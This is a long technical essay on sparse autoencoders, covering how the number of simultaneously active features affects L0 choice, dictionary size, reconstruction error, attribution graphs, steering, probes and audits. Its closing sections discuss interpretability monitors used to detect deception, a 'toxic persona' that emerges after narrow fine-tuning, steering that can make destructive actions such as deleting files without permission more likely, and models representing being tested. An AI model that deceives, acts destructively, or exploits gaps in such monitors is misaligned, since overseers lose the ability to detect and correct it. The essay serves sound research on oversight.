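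For language models, the paper fits the loss of four model families with up to about 70 billion parameters as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d^(0.91 ± 0.04), where d is the model's width. The paper also treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature and finds that the output layer's directions for tokens have squared overlaps of roughly 1/d.

In the main experiments, an average of one feature is active at every width. In a separate test that varies this average from 1 to about 7.5, the loss is proportional to it and the exponent stays the same. Neither experiment covers the case that matters here, in which the active count k grows with the width d. If k grew as d^a, the loss would be proportional to k/d = d^(a−1) and would fall more slowly than 1/d. Under the quadratic rule that Guo and colleagues found, the slowdown would be about twice as large.

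Taken literally, the measured exponent of 0.91 would allow little growth in k. Even if growth in k were the only reason the exponent is below 1, a tenfold increase in width would raise k by about 23% under the linear rule and 11% under the quadratic one. I wouldn't put much weight on these figures. The toy network only has to reproduce the features it receives, so extra active features can only add to its loss, whereas in a language model they would also improve predictions. Larger models are also deeper as well as wider, and according to the paper, depth should account for part of the loss. Shi and colleagues also point out that measurements of the output layer do not show why the loss falls in the network as a whole.

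### Models of different shapes

If width limits what a model can store, models of different shapes should store different features. This leads to an argument that superposition conflicts with universality, the idea that equally good models trained on the same data learn the same features.

Suppose models A and B have the same number of parameters and about the same loss, but B is twice as wide. B then has about a quarter as many layers, because the number of parameters per layer grows with the square of width. If both models learn the same features and each feature belongs to one layer, each layer of B has to hold four times as many features in twice as many dimensions. To pack features twice as densely, B would need features that are active less often. But how often a feature occurs depends on the text, which is the same for both models. If this argument is right, either the models have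 different features or superposition doesn't fully explain how they represent them.

With four times as many features at the same frequencies, B has four times as many active in each layer. Its typical error is then √(4k/2d), which is 41% higher than A's. That is a disadvantage, but it is a contradiction only if A had no room to spare. One reply to the argument was that a layer might run out of meaningful features before it runs out of room.

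The assumption that each feature belongs to one layer is also doubtful, because the residual stream carries features from layer to layer. If every feature instead stayed in the stream to the end, the last layers of both models would hold the same features, and B would have 29% *less* noise because it is wider. The truth is presumably between these two extremes, so the argument does not establish which model has the harder task.

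This strict form of universality is implausible. Another objection was that networks trained on a task as simple as modular addition can learn different algorithms that work equally well.

Shape had little effect on performance in the comparison mentioned earlier, where models with widths of 1,600 and 4,288 had losses within 3% of each other. If the loss due to interference is inversely proportional to width, it should be 63% lower in the wider model. Perhaps having only 6 layers instead of 48 raises the wider model's loss by about as much as the reduced interference lowers it, or perhaps interference contributes little to the loss at these widths.

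### Whether real models are near the limit

Nobody knows k or m for a real model, so this calculation uses a rough estimate of k = 200 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, which has width 2,304. If feature directions were random and strengths equal, the typical error would be 0.29, and thresholds could not reliably separate the 200 active features from even a dozen absent ones. The layer would need a width of about 8,700 to hold the 32,768 features that would fill the autoencoder's dictionary.

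Allowing errors helps less than it did at a width of 8,192. With a threshold of 0.8, the layer would detect about 150 of the 200 active features and have about 110 false alarms. That is a lot of mistakes, so if the estimate is about right, Gemma must be benefiting from something the random model leaves out.

The features may differ in strength. The noise depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so weak features add little to it. Suppose 20 features have strength 1 and 180 have strength 0.2. The squares sum to 27.2, and the typical error at Gemma's width is 0.11. The model could then read the 20 strong features nearly as well as if only 27 features, all of strength 1, were active. Each weak feature would be less than twice the typical error, so a threshold would often miss it or produce false alarms.

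The model also doesn't need to read every feature in the same place. A neuron that responds to one feature can give at most one false alarm per token, however many features the layer stores. In Li and colleagues' analysis of random directions, the noise depends on every feature active in the vector, but the logarithms in their formula depend only on the features that a component reads. If a component reads a quarter of the active features, it needs four times the width it would need if the others were inactive.

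Training may also have arranged the feature directions so that features that occur together interfere less than they would if their directions were random. If training did this well, a model could have many more features active than these formulas allow. Measuring this effect requires the feature directions, which come from sparse autoencoders, and their encoders are subject to the same interference when they read the vector.

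## Training sparse autoencoders if the active count grows

A sparse autoencoder has a harder task than the model's own layers because it has to work out the feature directions from the activation vectors alone, while training has already given each layer the directions it reads. The classical guarantees for this kind of problem stop holding when the active count is still very small, but recovery often works at much higher counts.

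### When a sparse explanation is unique

Suppose for now that we know the feature directions. A vector identifies its active features only if no other combination that is at least as sparse produces the same vector. The Donoho–Elad condition guarantees this when

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where μ is the largest overlap (the absolute dot product) between any two directions of length 1.

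*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the proof. If two different combinations produce the same vector, subtracting one from the other gives a combination that adds up to zero, so the directions used in the two combinations are linearly dependent. In a group of p directions, each direction's overlaps with the others add up to at most (p − 1)μ, and the directions are independent if that bound is below 1. A dependent group therefore needs at least 1 + 1/μ directions. If one combination uses fewer than half that many, the other has to use more than half.

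For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the usual estimate of μ is √(4 ln m / d), or about 0.12, so the condition covers at most four active features. This estimate is slightly too high, but a more exact one only raises the limit to five. Better-spaced directions would raise it further, but never above 32, because any million directions in that space have a μ of at least 0.0156.

The Donoho–Elad condition is so restrictive because it treats every pair of directions as if it overlapped as much as the worst pair. With probability 1, any 4,096 random directions in this space are linearly independent, so a combination of up to 2,048 features is the sparsest one that produces its vector. However, finding that combination is NP-hard in general. Where the condition holds, Bruckstein and colleagues show that two practical methods always find the right features. One is a greedy algorithm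 that repeatedly adds the direction that reduces the error most, and the other minimises the total absolute strength of the features.

Practical methods also succeed beyond the condition if they are allowed to fail on a few combinations of features. Guarantees based on μ that cover every combination stop at an active count of order √d, but for almost all randomly chosen combinations the limit is of order d/log m (Kuppinger, Durisi and Bölcskei, 2010, *Where is Randomness Needed to Break the Square-Root Bottleneck?*). With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, √d is 64 and d/ln m is about 300, though both limits come with constants that matter at this size. The second limit may be too generous, because features in a text don't occur in random combinations.

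The autoencoder doesn't know the directions in advance. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) proves that sparse data can also determine the dictionary, up to an error that depends on the noise. Some of the original directions are recoverable even if one overestimates the dictionary's size. But a one-pass encoder trained by gradient descent may not find the dictionary, even when the data determine it.

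Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study that encoder directly in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. In one of their examples, the first feature has a direction to itself and strength 0.5, while the second and third point in opposite directions and have strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The vector contains only the difference between those two, so the autoencoder gives the first feature its correct value of 0.5 but gives the second, which is the strongest, only 0.2 and the third 0.

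They prove that the autoencoder recovers everything when the probability that a feature is absent approaches 1. The proof relies on inputs almost never having more than one active feature, so a tiny active fraction isn't enough for it to apply to a large model. In a layer with 200 of its million features active, each feature is absent 99.98% of the time on average, but the proof doesn't apply because 200 features are active at once. However, directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular rather than opposite, so a second active feature does much less damage than in the example.

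### Borrowing L0 from a smaller model

The easiest way to choose L0 for a new model is to reuse a value that worked on earlier models, such as one from the 20 to 100 range that Burget mentioned as a rule of thumb. If the new model has more features active at once than those models did, the reused value is too low.

Suppose a small model has 100 equally strong, perpendicular features active and a more capable one has 300. An autoencoder with an L0 of 100 whose latents were all correct could reproduce only a third of the squared length of the more capable model's activation vectors. Training would push the latents towards mixtures of features that often occur together, as in the toy models of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and you couldn't detect this from the reconstruction error.

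Setting L0 very high to be safe causes the opposite problem, because latents become dense as L0 approaches the model's width, d. Ambiguity starts well before L0 reaches d, because once more than d/2 latents are active, even random directions no longer guarantee a unique combination. In GPT-2 Small, d/2 is 384, below the L0 of 512 at which Gao and colleagues saw dense latents. With noise or a tolerance for error, the ambiguity probably begins below d/2.

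For Gemma 2 2B, the two risks are still far apart. The rough estimate of 200 active features is less than a fifth of d/2, which is 1,152. That ratio stays the same if k grows in proportion to width. If better data or post-training makes a model more capable and raises k without changing the width, the gap narrows, but k would have to rise more than fivefold to close it.

Autoencoders recover much better from a high starting L0 than from a low one, so it makes sense to start high and lower L0 during training. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) train their TopK autoencoders this way in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, lowering K from 128 to 32 over the first tenth of training. The trainer still has to choose the final L0.

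### The cost of more features and of more active ones

A model with more features in total needs a larger dictionary, which takes much more arithmetic to train, but having more features active at once adds very little. With a million latents and a width of 4,096, the encoder does about 4.1 billion multiplications per token. A decoder that skips the zeros does about 0.4 million for 100 active latents and 1.2 million for 300.

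Commenters on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 LessWrong post, gave three rough estimates of how large the dictionary would have to be for a model of about 70 billion parameters. One reasoned that recovering the features should take about as many parameters as the model has, which at a width of 8,192 gives 8.5 million directions. Another assumed that the number of things a model can know is proportional to the square of its width. The largest estimate, about 500 million features, came from assuming that the model has memorised about 6 billion bits and that each feature accounts for 12 of them.

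The table shows what each answer would mean for an autoencoder with one latent per feature. The last column is an extrapolation from the training-data results described below.

| Basis of the estimate | Features | Autoencoder parameters | Distinct activation vectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| model's parameter count | 8.5 million | 140 billion | 10 to 20 billion |
| width squared | 67 million | 1.1 trillion | 80 to 160 billion |
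| memorised bits | 500 million | 8.2 trillion | 0.6 to 1.2 trillion |

The largest of these autoencoders would have more than a hundred times as many parameters as the model it explains. The commenter who made this estimate didn't expect sparse autoencoders to work at that scale anyway.

The figure of 6 billion bits may also be far too low. Morris (2025) measured the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which comes to 252 billion bits for 70 billion parameters, or 21 billion features at 12 bits each. But that is the most a model can memorise about its training data, and memorised bits don't convert to features at a fixed rate. The estimate of 500 million features also covers the whole model. Split evenly across 80 layers, that would be about 6 million per layer, though the residual stream carries many features through several layers.

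The cost in training data is better measured. Koriagin and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with K fixed at 32. They varied how many different activation vectors the autoencoder saw while keeping the total number of training steps constant, so a smaller set meant more repetition. Quality rose quickly with the number of distinct vectors and then levelled off. At the largest budget, 1.28 billion tokens, it levelled off somewhere in these ranges:

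| Dictionary size | Distinct vectors needed | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 20 to 40 million | 65.3% |
| 32,768 | 40 to 80 million | 68.1% |
| 65,536 | 80 to 160 million | 70.3% |
| 131,072 | 160 to 320 million | 72.0% |

That is roughly 1,200 to 2,400 distinct vectors per latent at every size. The estimates in the table depend on this ratio still holding for dictionaries 65 to 3,800 times larger than any tested, which is a big assumption.

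If training data has to grow in proportion to the dictionary's size, compute grows with the square of that size, because a larger dictionary also takes more compute per token. Templeton and colleagues found slightly slower growth, because the best number of latents increased somewhat faster than the best number of training steps as their compute budget grew.

These data requirements are for reconstruction, and learning stable latents takes more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. An autoencoder can therefore do well on functional tests even though most of its latents would be different if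 it were trained on more data.

A higher active count may also affect how much data is needed. An autoencoder can learn a feature only if the feature appears in its training data. If a feature appears with probability p, the chance that it is absent from U independent tokens is (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens has an 85% chance of being absent from 160 million tokens. If k doubles while the total number of features stays the same, the average feature appears twice as often, which helps, but each example also contains twice as many other features.

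In a simple model these effects cancel. Suppose the features are independent and we estimate a feature's direction by averaging the vectors in which it appears, after subtracting the overall mean. The squared noise in that average is proportional to k divided by the number of examples. Since the number of examples is also proportional to k, the noise depends on the total number of features, m, and the number of tokens, but hardly on k. On this reasoning, the amount of data needed grows with m. The main extra training work from a higher k is the search for the right L0, since each value tried requires training another autoencoder.

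### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse autoencoder leaves part of every activation vector unexplained, and a larger dictionary removes only some of this error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) splits the error into two parts by fitting the best linear map from the activation vector to the error vector. The part this map predicts is the linear error, and the remainder is the non-linear error.

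The split is informative because a missing latent should cause mostly linear error. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, the error contains that feature's direction times its strength, and a dot product with the activation vector approximates that strength.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60, they fitted the unexplained share of variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

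where n is the dictionary size. The non-linear part stayed at about 0.122 whatever the size. Putting these together gives the following breakdown.

| Dictionary size | Total unexplained | Shrinks as the dictionary grows | Linear, but remains | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| about 1 million | 22% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| unlimited | 19% | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

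With a million latents, more than half of the remaining error is non-linear. The last row assumes that the trends continue indefinitely. Outside the models' middle layers, the non-linear error did fall somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were few autoencoders to compare in those layers.

The non-linear error seems to contain fewer unlearned features. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error, the one for the non-linear part did modestly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts damage the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

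A weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of the error either. Replacing the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for good latents separately for each vector cut the total error by 3 to 5% and left the non-linear part almost unchanged. The dictionary and the number of active latents stayed the same.

The non-linear error did fall when more latents were active, which makes it relevant to k. A limit on active latents produces non-linear error even if the dictionary is perfect. Take two features with perpendicular directions and an autoencoder that can use only one latent at a time:

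| Strengths of the two features | Left out |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 and 3 (the sum of the rows above) | 3 and 0, or 0 and 3 |

If the error were linear, the last row would be 1 and 1, the sum of the first two. The error depends on which other features are present and how strong they are, so no linear map can predict it fully. Neither a larger dictionary of the same features nor a better encoder with the same limit would help.

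If stronger models have more features active, sparse autoencoders trained on them at a fixed L0 should have more non-linear error. This explanation fits what Engels and colleagues found, but curved features could also leave an error that depends more on L0 than on dictionary size.

The closest thing to a test across models measures only the total error. Koriagin and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents and K = 32 on middle layers of three Qwen3 models. The autoencoders explained 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Error also rose with model size in the GPT-4 family, and the cause is unclear in both cases. The larger Qwen3 model is twice as wide, so its dictionary is half as large relative to width, and the extra error may come from features missing from the dictionary rather than from more features being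 active at once.

Results on Llama-3.1-8B give a better idea of how much a fixed L0 can matter. Koriagin and colleagues' fitted law predicts that autoencoders with K = 32 can explain at most 76.0% of the variance, however large their dictionary or training set. A JumpReLU autoencoder with only 32,768 latents, about 100 of them active, explained 76.3%. Its design also differs, but TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders of the same size differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the number of active latents probably accounts for most of the gain.

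### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can also make general latents worse. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one, such as separate latents for "the" in different branches of mathematics. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains, but it stops firing in some cases where a more specific latent has taken over its part of the vector.

Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with "a" and another for the word "apple". Both are active on every "apple". A sparse autoencoder with a separate latent for each feature would use two of its allowed active latents on that token, but it would use only one if it learned a latent that combined them. The "begins with a" latent would then not activate on "apple", even though the model still represents that property.

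Absorption lets an autoencoder use fewer active latents, which helps most when few can be active, so setting L0 too low for a capable model would encourage it. Training on more data does not solve this. Koriagin and colleagues found that absorption rose as the autoencoder saw more varied data at two of the three dictionary sizes they tested, while reconstruction kept improving or levelled off.

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, address this problem by nesting dictionaries inside one another. For example, the first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the vector on their own, as does a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. A specific latent in the outer part can't fire in place of a general inner one, because the inner dictionary has to reconstruct the vector without the specific one. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, this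 reduced absorption and improved sparse probing, but made reconstruction slightly worse.

Nesting doesn't remove the need for a higher L0, and may increase it. If the general latent and the specific one both fire on "apple", the token uses two active latents where an absorbing autoencoder would use one. The inner dictionaries are also deliberately too small to hold all the features, and an autoencoder with too few latents tends to mix features that occur together.

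### Adapting L0

BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders can use more latents on tokens that need them, which would matter if k rose mainly on difficult tokens. In Koriagin and colleagues' comparison, however, BatchTopK explained no more variance than ordinary TopK at the same average L0. Flexible allocation also can't make up for a general shortage of active latents. If tokens have 300 active features on average and the average L0 is 100, giving one token more latents leaves fewer for others.

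The average therefore has to adapt to the model, and none of the methods described earlier for choosing L0 does this reliably yet.

Engels and colleagues suggest giving the autoencoder a separate channel for a small number of dense directions. This channel could carry signals present at nearly every token, such as position in a sentence, and leave the active latents for sparse features.

Cui and colleagues keep the number of latents the same and change the loss to give less weight to coordinates of the activation vector that mix many features. In their experiments, this made latents more interpretable. It is less obvious how to apply this loss to the residual stream, where the coordinates are arbitrary and most of them mix many features.

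### Training the model to be sparse

A more radical option is to change the subject model so that its concepts are easier to separate. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are zero and each neuron has only a few connections. When they pruned these models to the parts needed for simple tasks, they often found small circuits whose neurons corresponded to recognisable concepts. Sparser weights made the models less capable. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number by current standards.

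A weight-sparse model has few connections between neurons, but it could still have hundreds of features active at a token, with each neuron taking input from only some of them. That would limit the interference at each neuron, and might make a sparse autoencoder unnecessary if the neurons themselves are interpretable.

Penalising active neurons, as Cetin and colleagues did, reduces accuracy very little. But the penalty applies to neurons inside the MLPs, so the residual stream can still accumulate as many features as before.

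## Reading and auditing a model with many features active at once

Suppose researchers correctly train an autoencoder on a model with a high active count k, so that each latent matches one feature and L0 equals k. A person or program still has to read the autoencoder's output, and how much a high k matters depends on what that reader wants to know.

### How long the list gets

A short conversation with a chatbot might have 1,000 tokens, which gives 1,000 activation vectors per layer. The table shows how many active latents someone would have to read, and how long that would take at five seconds per latent and 40 hours a week. The last two columns are for a model with 80 layers, the number in Llama-3 70B.

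| Active latents per token | One layer | Time to read | 80 layers | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 1.7 weeks | 4 million | 2.7 years |
| 200 | 200,000 | 7 weeks | 16 million | 11 years |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 35 weeks | 80 million | 53 years |

This overstates the work somewhat, because many latents fire repeatedly. If the latents in the transcript fire on an average of 20 tokens each, then with 200 active per token the reader has 10,000 different latents to look up in one layer, which takes about 14 hours.

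A reader would also learn little from many of these latents. Templeton and colleagues looked up the five most active latents on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". They were for the Golden Gate Bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. All five are correct, but the other four add almost nothing to the first.

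### Picking out the latents that matter

Often the reader only wants to explain one output, such as a refusal. The direct method is ablation, which means setting one latent to zero, running the model again and measuring the change. If 200 latents are active per token, ablating each one separately at each token of a 1,000-token transcript would take 200,000 runs for a single layer.

Attribution estimates all of these effects from one gradient calculation. If the question is why the model preferred token a to token b, the attribution of latent i is

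$$z_i \; v_i \cdot \nabla_x(\ell_a - \ell_b)$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's value, $v_i$ is its direction and the ℓ's are the model's scores for the two tokens. Suppose one latent has a value of 10 but a dot product with the gradient of only 0.01, while another has a value of 2 and a dot product of 0.5. Their attributions are 0.1 and 1, so the less active latent matters ten times as much.

Templeton and colleagues ranked latents in Claude 3 Sonnet by ablation effect, attribution and activation strength on the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They measured ablation effects and attributions on the model's preference for the correct answer, Sacramento, over Albany. The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five ranked highest by attribution, but by activation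 strength the Lakers latent ranked 70th and the California latent 97th. Eight of the ten latents with the strongest attributions were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active.

They call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison tokens, attribution sometimes found latents broadly related to trivia questions or geography, and on some prompts it found mostly latents for the words of the input or output. Still, in the cases where they ablated every active latent, the two measures had a correlation of 0.8.

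With attribution, a reader can look at just the ten latents that most affect an output, whether 50 or 1,000 are active. But those ten are specific to that output, and a 1,000-token reply has 1,000 outputs. Attribution also misses anything the model represents but doesn't use for that output, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs extend the method over many layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graphs have a node for every active latent at every token, and arrows for the effects of one latent on another. Error nodes represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce. They have arrows going out but none coming in, so nobody can trace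 them back.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that travels along paths with no error nodes. It is usually lower, because a path has to avoid error nodes at every step. If errors supply 10% of the influence at each step, a three-step path avoids them about 73% of the time.

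Ameisen and colleagues reported an average of 88 active latents per token and a reconstruction error of 11.5% for an 18-layer research model, and 235 active latents and an error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model. We would expect this if more capable models have more features active at once, but the counts are totals across all layers. The research model's transcoder covered 17 layers, so it had about five active latents per layer. Haiku would have the same number per layer if it had about 45 layers, but Anthropic has not published its layer count. The two transcoders also had different dictionary sizes, and the sparsity penalty affected both counts.

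Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of arrows, so the researchers prune them. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, they got the following results, counting the pruned nodes as errors.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A reader can therefore get a graph of almost any size by accepting a less complete explanation.

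More active latents can also make a graph look more complete. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder designs. The best had 360 active latents per token and a replacement score of 0.617, so 38% of the influence still passed through errors. A JumpReLU design had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes that high score to the design's 452 active latents, which gave influence more routes around the errors.

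Memory also limits the size of these graphs. Hanna and Ameisen kept only the 7,500 most influential latents per graph, partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) allowed 100,000. If each of 40 layers had 200 active latents, one token would exceed the 7,500 limit and 13 tokens would exceed the 100,000 limit.

Some graphs fail for reasons unrelated to the number of active latents. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. The graphs also don't explain how the model computes its attention patterns. When Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end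 of the Second World War, the graph showed that it had copied the letter "B" from the right option, but not how it had recognised that option.

### Finding a known concept

A high k harms monitoring for a single concept less than it harms other uses of the dictionary. If the dictionary has a latent for that concept, a program reads one number per token, however many other latents are active. The other features matter only if their interference wrongly activates the latent.

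Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic itself rated most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent as irrelevant to the bridge. The name fits only the strongest activations, which the post estimates at less than 10% of the total. An alarm based on the "code error" latent would therefore go off too often, and raising its threshold would make it miss real errors. One commenter replied that weak activations also have less effect on the model's predictions, so giving them less weight is reasonable.

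A large dictionary may also have many latents for one concept. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. A program therefore has to check groups of latents, which produces more false alarms. If each latent wrongly flags 1% of transcripts, independently of the others, eleven latents together wrongly flag about 10% and a hundred wrongly flag 63%.

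### Claiming that a concept is absent

An auditor may want to show that a model did *not* represent something, such as an intention to deceive. That requires a dictionary with a latent for nearly everything the model represents, and no published dictionary comes close. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for about 40% of the London boroughs, so finding no active latent for one of those boroughs is no evidence that the model isn't representing it.

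Suppose an auditor initially gives a 10% chance that a concept is present, and the dictionary has a 60% chance of containing a latent that would detect it. If no such latent fires, the chance that the concept is present falls only to about 4%. If the dictionary instead had a 99% chance of containing such a latent, it would fall to about 0.1%.

Dictionaries are most likely to miss rare concepts, which may well include the ones an auditor cares about. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live latents. By that estimate, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of containing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

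Audit results can also differ between dictionaries. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-related latents from the one-million-latent dictionary and found related latents for only 7 in the published list for the 34-million-latent dictionary. A commenter objected that the published list wasn't exhaustive and estimated an 80% chance of finding at least some of the missing latents with full access. Another suggested training autoencoders on text that contains the concepts of interest. An autoencoder trained only on chess data had produced only chess latents. Training on selected text could improve coverage of concepts the auditor has thought of, but not of others.

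Raising L0 would not recover the missing boroughs, because the dictionary has no latents for them. But setting L0 too low also leaves gaps, because the autoencoder has to omit some active features even if the dictionary has latents for all of them.

Inactive latents can also help explain an output. Ameisen and colleagues found latents in Haiku that lead it to decline a question, and latents for familiar names that switch the first group off. To explain why the model answered, a reader has to notice that the first group is inactive, among tens of millions of other inactive latents. The researchers noticed this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

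### Steering

To steer a model, researchers add a latent's direction to the activation vector or fix the latent at an unusual value. This can work well when the latent has a clear meaning. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a latent for code errors at a high positive value, Claude 3 Sonnet made up an error message for correct code. When they fixed it at a large negative value, the model predicted what some faulty code would have printed without the bug.

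Mixed latents cause larger errors in steering than in reading. Suppose features A and B each have a maximum strength of 8, and a latent that should represent A points along 0.95A + 0.3B. Fixing the latent at 80, ten times the normal maximum, also adds B at a strength of 24, three times B's maximum. Setting L0 too low produces such mixtures, which could explain cases where steering has odd side effects or makes a model incoherent.

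Having more features active at once would not explain every problem with steering. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that steering with latents for transgressive actions made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because the latents could also make the model more cautious. Knowing what a latent represents is therefore not enough to predict the effect of steering with it. Anthropic also tested how a large set of directions affected destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The three groups with reliable effects were made up of emotion and personality vectors, which researchers get without an autoencoder, by comparing activations on contrasting texts.

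Sparse autoencoders were also not competitive with simpler methods in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on Gemma 2 models. Prompting was the most effective way to steer the models.

### Comparisons with probes

A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept directly from the activation vector. In 2025 Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether using latents improves on ordinary probes across 113 classification tasks. They included versions with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where a good dictionary might have helped most. For each task they picked the method that did best on held-out examples, first from a set of ordinary classifiers and then from the same set with latent-based classifiers added. Adding the latent-based classifiers did not consistently improve the results.

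Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. Probes detected harmful intent in users' requests almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts not in the training data. Classifiers that used a few latents did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

An unsuitable L0 could explain part of the gap, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got their best probing results at an L0 of around 200 and most released autoencoders have an L0 below 100. It probably does not explain all of it, because a probe can use the whole activation vector, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and is trained specifically for the concept in question. Ordinary classifiers also beat the best autoencoder in SynthSAEBench.

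These tests don't cover the main advantage of a dictionary, which is that it might contain concepts nobody thought to look for. Finding those concepts requires reading through the long list of active features, so a high k causes the most trouble where probes can't replace the dictionary.

### Supposed reasoning features

Several groups have looked for latents that represent reasoning by choosing those that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such latents in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents with the largest differences, found the words that activated each latent most, and inserted a few of those words into ordinary text. In the main experiments, this alone noticeably raised the activation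 of 45% to 90% of the latents.

They then had a language model look for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, the model wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning to keep it from activating. None of the 248 latents passed this test. Many activated on phrases like "Let's break down" or on the formal style of an explanation.

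This test was hard to pass because a latent had to respond to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else, and the search could run for ten rounds. The texts were only 64 tokens long, which left little room for reasoning. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which their test of single latents would not detect.

Their steering results are harder to interpret. The paper reports that strengthening three of these latents had little effect or reduced accuracy. Strengthening one of them reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention may have disrupted the model's answers in general instead of affecting its reasoning.

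Their explanation for the failures involves the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activations on reasoning text contain a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a second part of average strength b that varies over r perpendicular directions. Even with a perfect dictionary, an L1 penalty of weight λ limits the share of the varying part's squared length that the latents retain to at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{r}}{2b}$$

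When λ/b = 0.4, the limit is 48% for 25 directions and 5% for 100 directions. The cue survives much more easily because it is concentrated in one direction.

Too strong a penalty λ, and hence too low an L0, could explain why an autoencoder loses most of the variation between pieces of reasoning. Halving λ would raise the limit for 100 directions from 5% to 48%. But the recovered part would still be spread over 100 latents, so no single latent would represent reasoning. Changing L0 would not fix the selection method either, since even a correct latent for "wait" is more active on reasoning text because the word is more common there.

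### Audits of frontier models

Laboratories have used sparse autoencoders in audits mainly to look for known concepts and to investigate particular incidents. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used one on GPT-4o to study why training on bad advice in a narrow area can make a model misbehave more generally. They found a "toxic persona" latent that became more active after such training, and steering with it could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the model's internal representations changed during training, and experiments that suppressed its representation of being in a test.

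Anthropic trained an autoencoder on one layer of Claude Mythos Preview, about two-thirds of the way through, and used it to monitor training transcripts. An automated process found latents for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. A program then recorded each latent's highest value in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

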